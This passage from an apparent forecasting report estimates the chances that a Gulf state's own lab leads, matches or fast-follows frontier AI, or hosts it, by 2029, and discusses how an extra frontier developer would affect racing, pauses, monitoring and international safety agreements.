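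A probability of 0.15 is fair for the last step. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) reports that Grok 4 had the largest estimated training run of any model as of September 2025, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Yet Grok 4 had led one index for only four weeks before GPT-5 overtook it. Epoch AI suspects that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size. Chinese laboratories, which have far more researchers than the Gulf, have not managed a lasting lead either. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* treats as unresolved whether a Chinese laboratory can reach and hold first place on a major leaderboard. The generous figure of 0.3 would make a newcomer about as likely to lead as one of the established companies, even though the newcomer would have fewer chips than most of them.

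Multiplying the revised probabilities, 0.10 × 0.45 × 0.15, gives about 0.7 per cent. Buying control of a frontier company is a separate route, because models whose pre-training starts after the purchase would count, and it might add 0.2 percentage points. The total is again about 1 per cent, though getting compute is now a harder step than finding researchers.

### Following, matching and hosting

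A fast follower needs less of every input than the leader does. The test requires two successive flagship models, each no more than six months behind the frontier. If the institute keeps releasing models nine months apart, the first has to appear by about March 2029, so the chips and staff must be in place during 2028.

The lab would probably need a few hundred megawatts. Suppose OpenAI's final runs use 0.5 GW. Six months of efficiency gains would cut that to about 0.3 GW, and training on stronger models' outputs could cut it to 0.1 GW, not counting power for experiments. The chance that a Gulf lab gets this much power by 2028 is about 0.40. If it also has the chips, it has perhaps a 0.55 chance of assembling some 300 people, including 100 with experience. Most companies that had both the computing capacity and the people got within about six months of the leaders, but Thinking Machines had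 money and well-known researchers and did not. Doing it twice in a row is harder, and there could be fewer open models to learn from, so a lab with both has an estimated 0.45 chance of doing it twice. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 10 per cent.

Nearly all of that 10 per cent belongs to the UAE. Saudi Arabia's newest large model, humain-m3, was released in September 2026 and has 428 billion parameters. Humain built it by continuing the pre-training of MiniMax's M3 on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic, according to *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026). Under the developer rule, humain-m3 still counts as MiniMax's model, though the project may teach Humain's engineers a lot.

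Parity requires only one model, but that model must be within three months of the best. With stricter estimates for the same steps, 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.35, the chain gives 3.5 per cent. The historical rate, scaled to the four and a half years between the institute's founding and the deadline, gives about 8 per cent. The historical rate reflects surprises that the chain omits, but only the chain accounts for the chip shortage, so 5 per cent is a sensible compromise.

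To pass the hosting test, a foreign company must run a leading model on at least one gigawatt in the country, so the forecast depends on construction. The Abu Dhabi campus needs another 800 MW in about 37 months, or 22 MW a month, roughly twice its pace so far. The builders have had time to learn and are already preparing the next phase, but the redesign against air attack will probably slow them down, so the chance of a finished gigawatt is about 0.55. War damage or a change in American export rules could still keep the chips out, so the estimated chance that they arrive is 0.85. OpenAI might also share the site with other tenants or use part of it for other work, so the estimated chance that it uses the full gigawatt for a leading model is also 0.85. Multiplying the three gives a 40 per cent chance, and Saudi projects raise the chance for the region to about 45 per cent.

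Demand for OpenAI's services in the country makes it more likely that the company will fill the site. In November the state oil company ADNOC signed a multi-year deal with OpenAI and G42 (Stanciuc, 2026, *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*). The government also wants AI agents at work in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years, according to EconoTimes.

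| Outcome | Chance by end of 2029 | Plausible range | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 1% | 0.2–3% | whether a government reserves a gigawatt for its own lab |
| Parity | 5% | 1–12% | the same, and the quality of the team |
| Fast follower or better | 10% | 4–25% | chips for the lab by 2028 |
| Host | 45% | 25–70% | the pace of construction |
| Part-owner | 99% | | Qatar already qualifies through Anthropic |

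A forecaster who keeps the 2030 deadline should raise the probability of hosting to about 60 per cent and of fast following to about 15 per cent, because another year allows more time for construction and recruitment. The extra year adds much less to the probability of leading, because the current leaders can also use it to advance.

### Four ways to get the chain wrong

The most damaging mistake is to multiply the probabilities of steps that share a cause as if the steps were independent. If a ruler decides on an all-out attempt, the chips, the recruits and good management all become more likely. Suppose the probability of that decision is 15 per cent, and that the steps are independent of one another both when the ruler makes it and when he or she does not.

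| | All-out attempt (15%) | No such attempt (85%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab gets the compute | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Lab gets the researchers | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Lab outruns the leaders | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.065 |
| All three | 4.1% | 0.02% | 0.64% |

Multiplying the three averages gives 0.14 per cent, but the right answer is 0.64 per cent because almost every success happens in the scenario where the ruler tries. The chain for leading avoids this error by estimating each step assuming the earlier ones have succeeded. Using the Gulf's overall chance of attracting 100 experienced researchers, without that assumption, would make the forecast too low.

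Long chains cause a related problem. Ten steps at 0.9 each give 35 per cent, and ten at 0.8 give 11 per cent, so lowering every estimate slightly cuts the result by about two thirds. With three steps, the same reduction cuts it by less than a third. A long chain also tends to describe only one route to the outcome. A forecaster might easily add "Washington renews the licences" and "the chips arrive on time" to the chain for leading and forget that a state could rent machines in another country.

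The third error is to count announcements as capacity. A forecaster who counted the full 5 GW planned for the Abu Dhabi campus and gave the national lab a tenth would credit it with 500 MW, two and a half times the middle case for 2030. Partnership announcements need the same care. TradeArabia's *G42 and Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs sign MoUs* (2026) reports memoranda of understanding between G42 and the new company of LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist. Such memoranda are usually not binding, and these do not move a research team to Abu Dhabi.

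Forecasters sometimes underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts for 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, the median forecast was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7 per cent. But the median was nearly 13 percentage points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks.

Faster progress would not help a newcomer at every step, so it does not justify raising every probability. If AI systems replaced researchers by 2028, the probability of the second step for leading could rise from 0.45 to 0.9. But the leaders would have the best of those systems first and far more chips to run them on, so the probability of the last step might fall from 0.15 to 0.08. The result would still be 0.7 per cent. Following might get easier when measured in months behind the frontier. A model 14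 points behind on the ECI is a year behind when the frontier gains 14 points a year, but only about six months behind if the frontier moves 1.9 times as fast. A lab that stayed 14 points behind would then come close to meeting the fast-follower test without getting any nearer to the leaders' capability. Expecting faster progress is therefore a reason to widen the range for leading and raise the estimate for following by a few percentage points.

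### What forecasters have published

No large public forecasting platform appears to have a question on whether a Gulf state's own lab will build, or even match, the world's best model. The closest questions differ in important ways.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, 43 people put the chance of "yes" at 85 per cent for PeterWildeford's question *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (2023). It resolved "yes" on 6 September 2023, the month Abu Dhabi released Falcon-180B. That model trailed GPT-4 by at least six months, so a lab could count under the question's rules and still fail every test this report applies to developers.

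Resolution rules explain another high forecast. In April 2025, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, put *Will a new lab create a top-performing AI frontier model before 2028?* at 90 per cent. Under the market's rules, any developer outside a fixed list of nine companies is a new lab, including established Chinese developers such as Alibaba. One trader pointed out that a newcomer needs a lot of money and a strong motive, and suggested that it might be a national government. Traders can agree with that and still expect a Chinese company to build such a model first.

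Another Manifold market, *By 2028, which country other than USA/China will be most important*, has a more modest estimate. In October 2025 its traders gave the UAE 6 per cent, the same as Japan, against 32 for the United Kingdom and 28 for France. One optimistic commenter argued that leading takes few top researchers, and that oil money could attract them from Europe and Asia. But a country could be "most important to AI" by hosting data centres or funding others, so the forecast for an Emirati lab that leads the world ought to be well below 6 per cent.

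Metaculus forecasters have also estimated how many new labs will become leading labs before 2030 and within two years of their founding (*Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs*, 2024). They gave a 40 per cent chance of none or one in November 2025 and 50 per cent by June 2026, so they had become more doubtful about newcomers. The Abu Dhabi institute, founded in May 2025, would have only until May 2027 to qualify.

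In December 2025, forecasters on RAND's platform gave an 81 per cent chance that an American organisation would train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027, and a 55 per cent chance that a non-American one would (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Forecasted Questions*, 2025). The non-American forecast includes China, so it is weak evidence about the Gulf, whose best model used about a 400th of 10^27 FLOP. The Metaculus page for Wildeford's question also lists a forecast of the gap in 2030 between the largest models of authoritarian and other countries. The median is 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is tiny beside the 5 × 10^26 used for Grok 4. Only 24 people had answered, and the forecast looks too stale to use.

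### What the people involved expect

Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, is the best-known optimist. *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (Abigael, 2026) reports his argument that the country can sell intelligence where it once sold energy. Peng has said that the planned infrastructure could reach about four billion people, though that figure counts people within reach of the network, not customers. *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (Combs, 2026) reports that he called frontier open models "essential" when G42 joined the alliance in July. All of this could come true if Abu Dhabi only ran OpenAI's models and open models built by others, so it supports a high estimate for the UAE hosting frontier AI but is almost no evidence that the country will lead in building it.

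Eric Xing, who founded the Institute of Foundation Models, told Reuters that openness and competitive performance "are not mutually exclusive". MBZUAI wants the flagship to compete with leading open-weight models, which are four to eight months behind the best closed models on most measures. Meeting that goal would therefore put the institute near the fast-follower line. K2 Horizon shows that the institute can build a good model but still has some way to go.

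Justin Alexander of Rice University's Baker Institute has broader reasons for expecting the Gulf to play a major part in developing and using AI. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) points to the region's early recognition of AI's importance and to large projects by state-backed companies. Again, the Gulf could play a major part without having a leading model.

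Baloch's commentary for the Atlantic Council is more useful to a forecaster because it identifies an obstacle, the supply of talent, which Baloch considers the binding constraint. Baloch does not claim that the region has frontier capability yet, and argues that money gives it room to negotiate but that the chips and the best models still come from the United States and China. This caution carries some weight because Baloch works for an Abu Dhabi venture fund and so has an interest in the region's success. In the chain, the Gulf is also short of researchers, but whether a lab will get the chips is more doubtful. The two problems are linked, since few experienced people would join a lab without a large, guaranteed share of compute.

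In The National's *Middle East's AI future will be won on state capacity*, Moataz bin Ali, chief executive of Magna AI, argues that Gulf governments should focus on using AI in energy, ports, aviation and public services rather than on building frontier models. The state is the main buyer in those sectors and writes the rules, so it can move a system from trial to daily use faster than governments elsewhere can. The people in short supply would then be product owners, data stewards and safety engineers, who are easier to find than designers of frontier models. Magna AI has an interest in governments taking this advice, but the argument is sound on its own terms and matches what the Gulf states have mostly done. If they keep to this approach, the chance of an all-out attempt at frontier AI is below 15 per cent, and the chance of leading falls almost in proportion.

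### Observations that should change the estimate

The table shows roughly where each estimate should move after a single observation. The figures are judgements, but most come from changing the value of one step in a chain and multiplying again.

| Observation | Leading (now 1%) | Fast follower (now 10%) | Host (now 45%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Gulf lab pre-trains a model with over 10^26 FLOP before 2028 | 2% | 20% | 45% |
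| A government reserves over 1 GW for its own lab, with a budget and delivery dates | 4% | 25% | 45% |
| Ten or more senior people leave a leading developer together for a Gulf lab | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| The institute's next flagship is within six months of the frontier on the ECI | 2% | 30% | 45% |
| The next flagship is a year or more behind | 0.5% | 5% | 45% |
| Washington ends the UAE's exemptions from chip licences | 0.3% | 4% | 15% |
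| The main developers of open-weight models stop publishing | 1% | 6% | 45% |
| Foreign companies are running 1 GW in Abu Dhabi by the end of 2028 | 1% | 10% | 85% |

A run above 10^26 FLOP would be a clear break from the institute's past runs. *K2-Horizon* implies about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP for the flagship, including 1.9 trillion tokens of further training, which is about 40 times less. Its predecessor, K2-V2, took about 5 × 10^24 by the same formula, slightly more than any model in the newer family, so the institute's runs are not growing yet. The first two buildings in Abu Dhabi could do 10^26 FLOP in under four weeks. The larger run would cost over $200 million, against about $5 million for K2 Horizon's main pre-training, so a government that paid for it would be showing that it was serious. A run of this size will be weaker evidence over time, however, because American developers passed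 it in 2025, and by 2029 it will be small. Whether a run passes 10^26 FLOP can be checked as RAND's rules suggest, using the developer's own figure or, if there is none, Epoch AI's estimate.

If an event would raise an estimate, its absence has to lower it. Suppose the chance of such a run before 2028 is 30 per cent, and that it would lift the fast-follower estimate from 10 to 20 per cent. If 2027 ends without one, the estimate should fall to

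(10 − 0.3 × 20) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 6 per cent

A forecaster who responds only to good news will drift upwards with every press release.

Several of these observations would probably arrive together, and their effects overlap. Reserving a gigawatt triples the odds of following, and a run above 10^26 FLOP slightly more than doubles them. Applying both in full would raise the estimate to 43 per cent, which is too high, because even if the compute were certain, the chain would give only 0.55 × 0.45, or 25 per cent. The big run would also be some evidence of the engineers' skill, so 30 per cent might be fair after both.

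The effect of losing a chip licence depends on whose licence it is. If only G42's exemption lapses in April 2027, OpenAI and Oracle will still have theirs, so the lapse would hurt a national lab that rents from G42 much more than the campus. It might lower the fast-follower estimate from 10 to 7 per cent and the hosting estimate from 45 to 40 per cent. The much larger drop in the table is for a general withdrawal of licences, which would also affect the American tenants.

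## Judge what more frontier developers would mean for coordination

A Gulf laboratory that reached the frontier would become one more party to any agreement on how fast and how safely companies develop AI. Many people who want such agreements fear a larger number of capable developers. Two parties form one pair but six form 15, and one party that stays out or cheats can ruin the agreement for everyone else. If each party independently had a 95 per cent chance of keeping its word, two parties would both comply 90 per cent of the time, but six would all comply only 74 per cent.

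Monitoring compliance also costs more when there are more developers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause AI development. The pause holds only if each country gains at least as much from cooperating as it spends on the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance. In the paper's example, doubling the cost of monitoring makes a pause impossible from the start. Adding a third country could have that effect, because each government would have to monitor two others, though a shared inspectorate would avoid some of the duplication. A large number of countries doesn't by itself prevent agreement. Nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, but its members could check one another's compliance.

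### Teams that give up safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned an ability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI. The project succeeds with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise ends in disaster.

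Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A higher μ means that ability counts for more. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all precautions, which could decide the race if μ is 1 but seldom would if μ is 10.

If every team knows every ability, the ablest team wins, and it chooses the highest safety that does not tempt the runner-up to undercut it. Let Δ be the gap in ability between the two. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is also what winning would be worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The two are equal when

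s = Δ ÷ e

With an enmity of 1 and an ability gap of 0.8 between the leader and the runner-up, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. If a newcomer's ability falls halfway between theirs, the gap shrinks to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60 per cent. A newcomer less able than the runner-up leaves both the gap and the chance of disaster unchanged.

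The paper's formulas also cover teams that know only their own ability and teams that know no one's, including their own. The table uses these formulas to show the chance of disaster at an enmity of 1 when a sixth team joins five others.

| Range of ability (μ) | Teams know no abilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know all abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% → 83% | 83% → 86% | 83% → 86% |
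| 4 | 20% → 33% | 33% → 43% | 45% → 50% |
| 10 | 0% → 0% | 0.5% → 0.7% | 22% → 25% |

Adding a sixth team raises the risk most in the middle row. When μ is 1, five teams have already given up most of their safety. When μ is 10, the most able team usually wins, so cutting corners gains little. If teams know only their own ability, an extra team can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With μ at 10, for example, going from two teams to three lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. The enmity between teams can matter more than how many there are. With μ at 4 and all abilities known, halving the enmity among six teams cuts the risk from 50 to 31 per cent.

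The model assumes that a newcomer is as likely to be strong as anyone else, which is not true of a Gulf lab. Abu Dhabi's institute is about a year behind the leaders and publishes its models, so competitors know roughly how good it is. In the model, the institute would affect the winner's safety only if it entered the top two. The forecast gives a Gulf lab a 5 per cent chance of even matching the leaders by the end of 2029. A secretive state programme that was equally far behind could do more harm, because leaders who couldn't judge its strength might cut their precautions just in case.

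### How a larger field affects the pace

Teams in that model choose how much risk to take, but not how fast to go. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) covers the choice of pace between the point when AI automates machine-learning engineering and the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's own compute doubles every six months, and the lab chooses a fixed share of it for making models more capable. Safety research always gets 5 per cent. Reaching the second point earlier raises a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

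A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the total danger by more than a hurdle:

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

In the formula, N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ (kappa) is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. N multiplies r because each lab counts only its own part of the danger its speed creates. The rest of the formula is the reward for taking the prize from N − 1 rivals. With three labs, r at 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the hurdle is about 8.3 per cent a month. If one rule set the pace for all the labs, the hurdle would be 0.25 per cent.

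| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A third lab adds 22 percentage points of risk and a fourth adds six. A fifth adds none, because the labs are already spending all the compute they can on capability research. The common rule affects risk much more than the number of labs does. If only one of three labs slows to the common pace, the other two cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the industry gets about a quarter of the reduction in risk it would get if all three slowed to that pace.

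These percentages are illustrative. Gan took the 75 per cent figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three labs would spend half their compute on research. If the full-speed risk is 25 per cent, the common rule still cuts the risk to about 4 per cent, but the gap is much smaller.

Gan also gives each new lab as much compute as the existing ones. If a fourth lab instead arrived a year after the other three, and each leader's own danger stayed the same, Gan's contest formula would give each leader odds of about 2.5 to 1 of beating the newcomer. The leaders' hurdle would fall only from 8.3 to 8.2 per cent. A weak entrant would therefore give the leaders almost no extra reason to hurry, though its own model would still add some danger.

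Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that a more fragmented industry is faster and riskier. But they assume a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, whereas a Gulf government would add its own money.

### A follower can shorten a pause

A state lab could make coordination harder even if it never took the lead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. Both face a growing danger when the better model gets ahead of safety. If the danger is high enough, the leader can find it profitable to pause, but the follower keeps racing. The leader waits until safety or the follower catches up, so the pause is shorter when the follower is closer behind.

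In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan estimates how long the rival would need. A follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. If the leader halts, then

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

where δ (delta) is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, and u is the ratio of progress from copying to progress from the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. Copying slows as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer than the original lag. If copying supplies 80 per cent of the follower's progress, it takes about twice as long. A follower three months behind would need six months, and one that was a year behind, like Abu Dhabi's institute when it released K2 Horizon, would need about two years.

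Extra chips would cut that time. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, but would need only 4.4 with as much compute as the leader. Compute also keeps growing during a pause, so after two years the original follower would need 5.7 months to catch up, which leaves little time to detect cheating and respond. Gan finds that the two countries could sustain their pause for about 19 months, or 32 months if monitoring cost half as much.

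How long a pause can last depends on the closest follower outside the agreement. Chinese open-weight models are already about three months behind by some measures, so a Gulf lab six months behind would not shorten an American pause today. The lab would matter much more if the United States and China both paused and the Gulf state did not, because it might then be the closest competitor still advancing, though it would have few stronger models left to copy.

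A lab that is behind might also be less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 people in a game where an unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps and a safe choice moved them one. The results did not support their preregistered hypotheses. In a later analysis, seeing an opponent play unsafe nearly doubled a player's odds of doing the same. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. The experiment is weak evidence about how governments would behave.

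Secrecy also complicates agreements. Fudenberg and Koh find that a slower pace is harder to sustain when firms hide new capabilities until release. Firms in their model can respond to each other over time, and a delay in seeing a rival's progress lets the rival build a lead before others respond. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams take more risks when they know more about one another, but teams in their older model choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close only tempts them to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide because an agreement on pace is a continuing relationship.

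### Binding a state through its chip supplier

The US government could limit an Emirati lab without a treaty by adding conditions to the UAE's chip approvals, which already include conditions on Chinese ties and customer checks. A licence might require a lab to report training runs above a set size, admit inspectors or wait as long between models as American companies do. A pause agreed between the United States and China could then cover the UAE even if the UAE didn't sign it. G42's exemption comes up for renewal in April 2027, which gives officials an early chance to add such terms.

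Control over chip supply has limits. Chips already delivered keep working, so the threat to stop shipments affects the next model more than the current one. A supplier can also use this control to pursue trade or foreign policy goals and ignore safety. Each use of that control gives the customer one more reason to find another supplier.

Saudi Arabia could look elsewhere more easily, because Humain buys American chips and builds on a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. If either Washington or Beijing demanded restraint, the kingdom could rely more on partners from the other country, so each supplier might hesitate to press a customer it could lose. But if both governments put the same limits into their contracts, a state that depended on both would have no alternative. Chinese chips are also a weak substitute for now, because they trail TSMC's by years.

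### The case for more developers

People who want more frontier developers worry that a few companies and two governments will control the world's most powerful technology. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio named concentration of power as one of three major threats, along with catastrophic misuse and loss of control. French President Emmanuel Macron argued in the same week that every region should develop its own computing power and language models and be able to audit the systems it uses.

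An Emirati frontier lab would spread power among countries, but it would not spread power within the UAE because it would answer to a monarchy. It would also depend on chips that Washington licenses, so it would be less independent than its nationality suggests. A government can do much of the work of auditing without building a frontier model. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute tests models that other organisations made.

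More developers could also mean more outside scrutiny. The Abu Dhabi institute publishes its training data and code, so researchers can trace a model's behaviour back to the text it learned from, which they cannot do with Claude or GPT. Gan finds a larger benefit in an ideal case where every lab publishes its findings at once. Nobody could get ahead, and the labs would slow to the pace that a common rule would set.

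But that result requires every lab to publish, and the leaders do not. A single open lab shares its ideas but learns little from its competitors, so the race for the prize continues. A lab a year behind also publishes mostly what the leaders already know. If its models became dangerous, nobody could recall the downloaded weights, which would make a later agreement harder to enforce. The scrutiny is still valuable to researchers who study how training shapes models, and the risk is small while the institute's models trail other open ones.

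A third argument is about fairness to smaller states. A pause freezes the ranking of countries, so a government without an AI lab may see it as a way to keep latecomers out. A country with its own model has something to offer in negotiations and more to lose if they fail. Hosting or owning part of a frontier company can give a country a similar stake without adding another competitor. Abu Dhabi, for instance, could let inspectors examine a gigawatt of computing hardware that American companies use, and a verified pause would need that kind of access. However, a host that depends on rent from these companies has a reason to be lenient with them.

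In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a government lab that puts safety first could encourage private competitors to behave more cautiously (UChicago Harris, 2026). But the Gulf labs exist mainly for economic and national reasons. A state lab that set out to lead the world would behave much like another company in the race, so the argument would apply only if its government committed the lab to caution and outsiders could check that it complied.

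### Who has joined the proposals of 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing. In November, Amodei outlined American legislation that would include outside testing and a wait before companies use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

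| Proposal | Who has signed or would have to comply | Gulf participation |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Individual scientists | Not open to states or labs as such |
| Amodei's November proposals | American frontier labs, if Congress acts | None, unless chip licences copy the terms |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | No Gulf company |
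| Paris Call | Six countries, ten companies and four civil-society groups at launch | Bahrain, but no Gulf lab |
| UN framework | Not yet written | Nothing to join yet |

The White House Accord of 29 September commits its six signers to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. It is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development, so Gan concludes that it would not slow the race. Nvidia is the signer most connected to the Gulf, since both the UAE and Saudi Arabia are building with its chips, but the accord covers safety controls, not sales.

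Bahrain's support for the Paris Call is the only formal participation by a Gulf state in any of the five. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signers on 9 November as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, the United States and China were not on the list. The declaration remains open to others, so a forecaster should check the list again.

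Signers of the Paris Call promise common methods for evaluating frontier models, a public repository of results and independent outside evaluation. They also promise to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The government that owns a state-backed lab would set or recognise that lab's standards, so independent evaluators would matter more than they do for a private company. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among the areas that need urgent results, but the official Canadian version omits it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call is too weak.

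In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres called that month for a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, and in November he asked countries to develop one within a year. As UN members, the UAE and Saudi Arabia could help write it.

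The United States, which licenses their chips, would oppose a UN framework. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology. Amodei told the Security Council that countries could start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. A Gulf state could sign such a ban without slowing its lab. Adding more parties would do little harm, because none would have to give up its competitive position.
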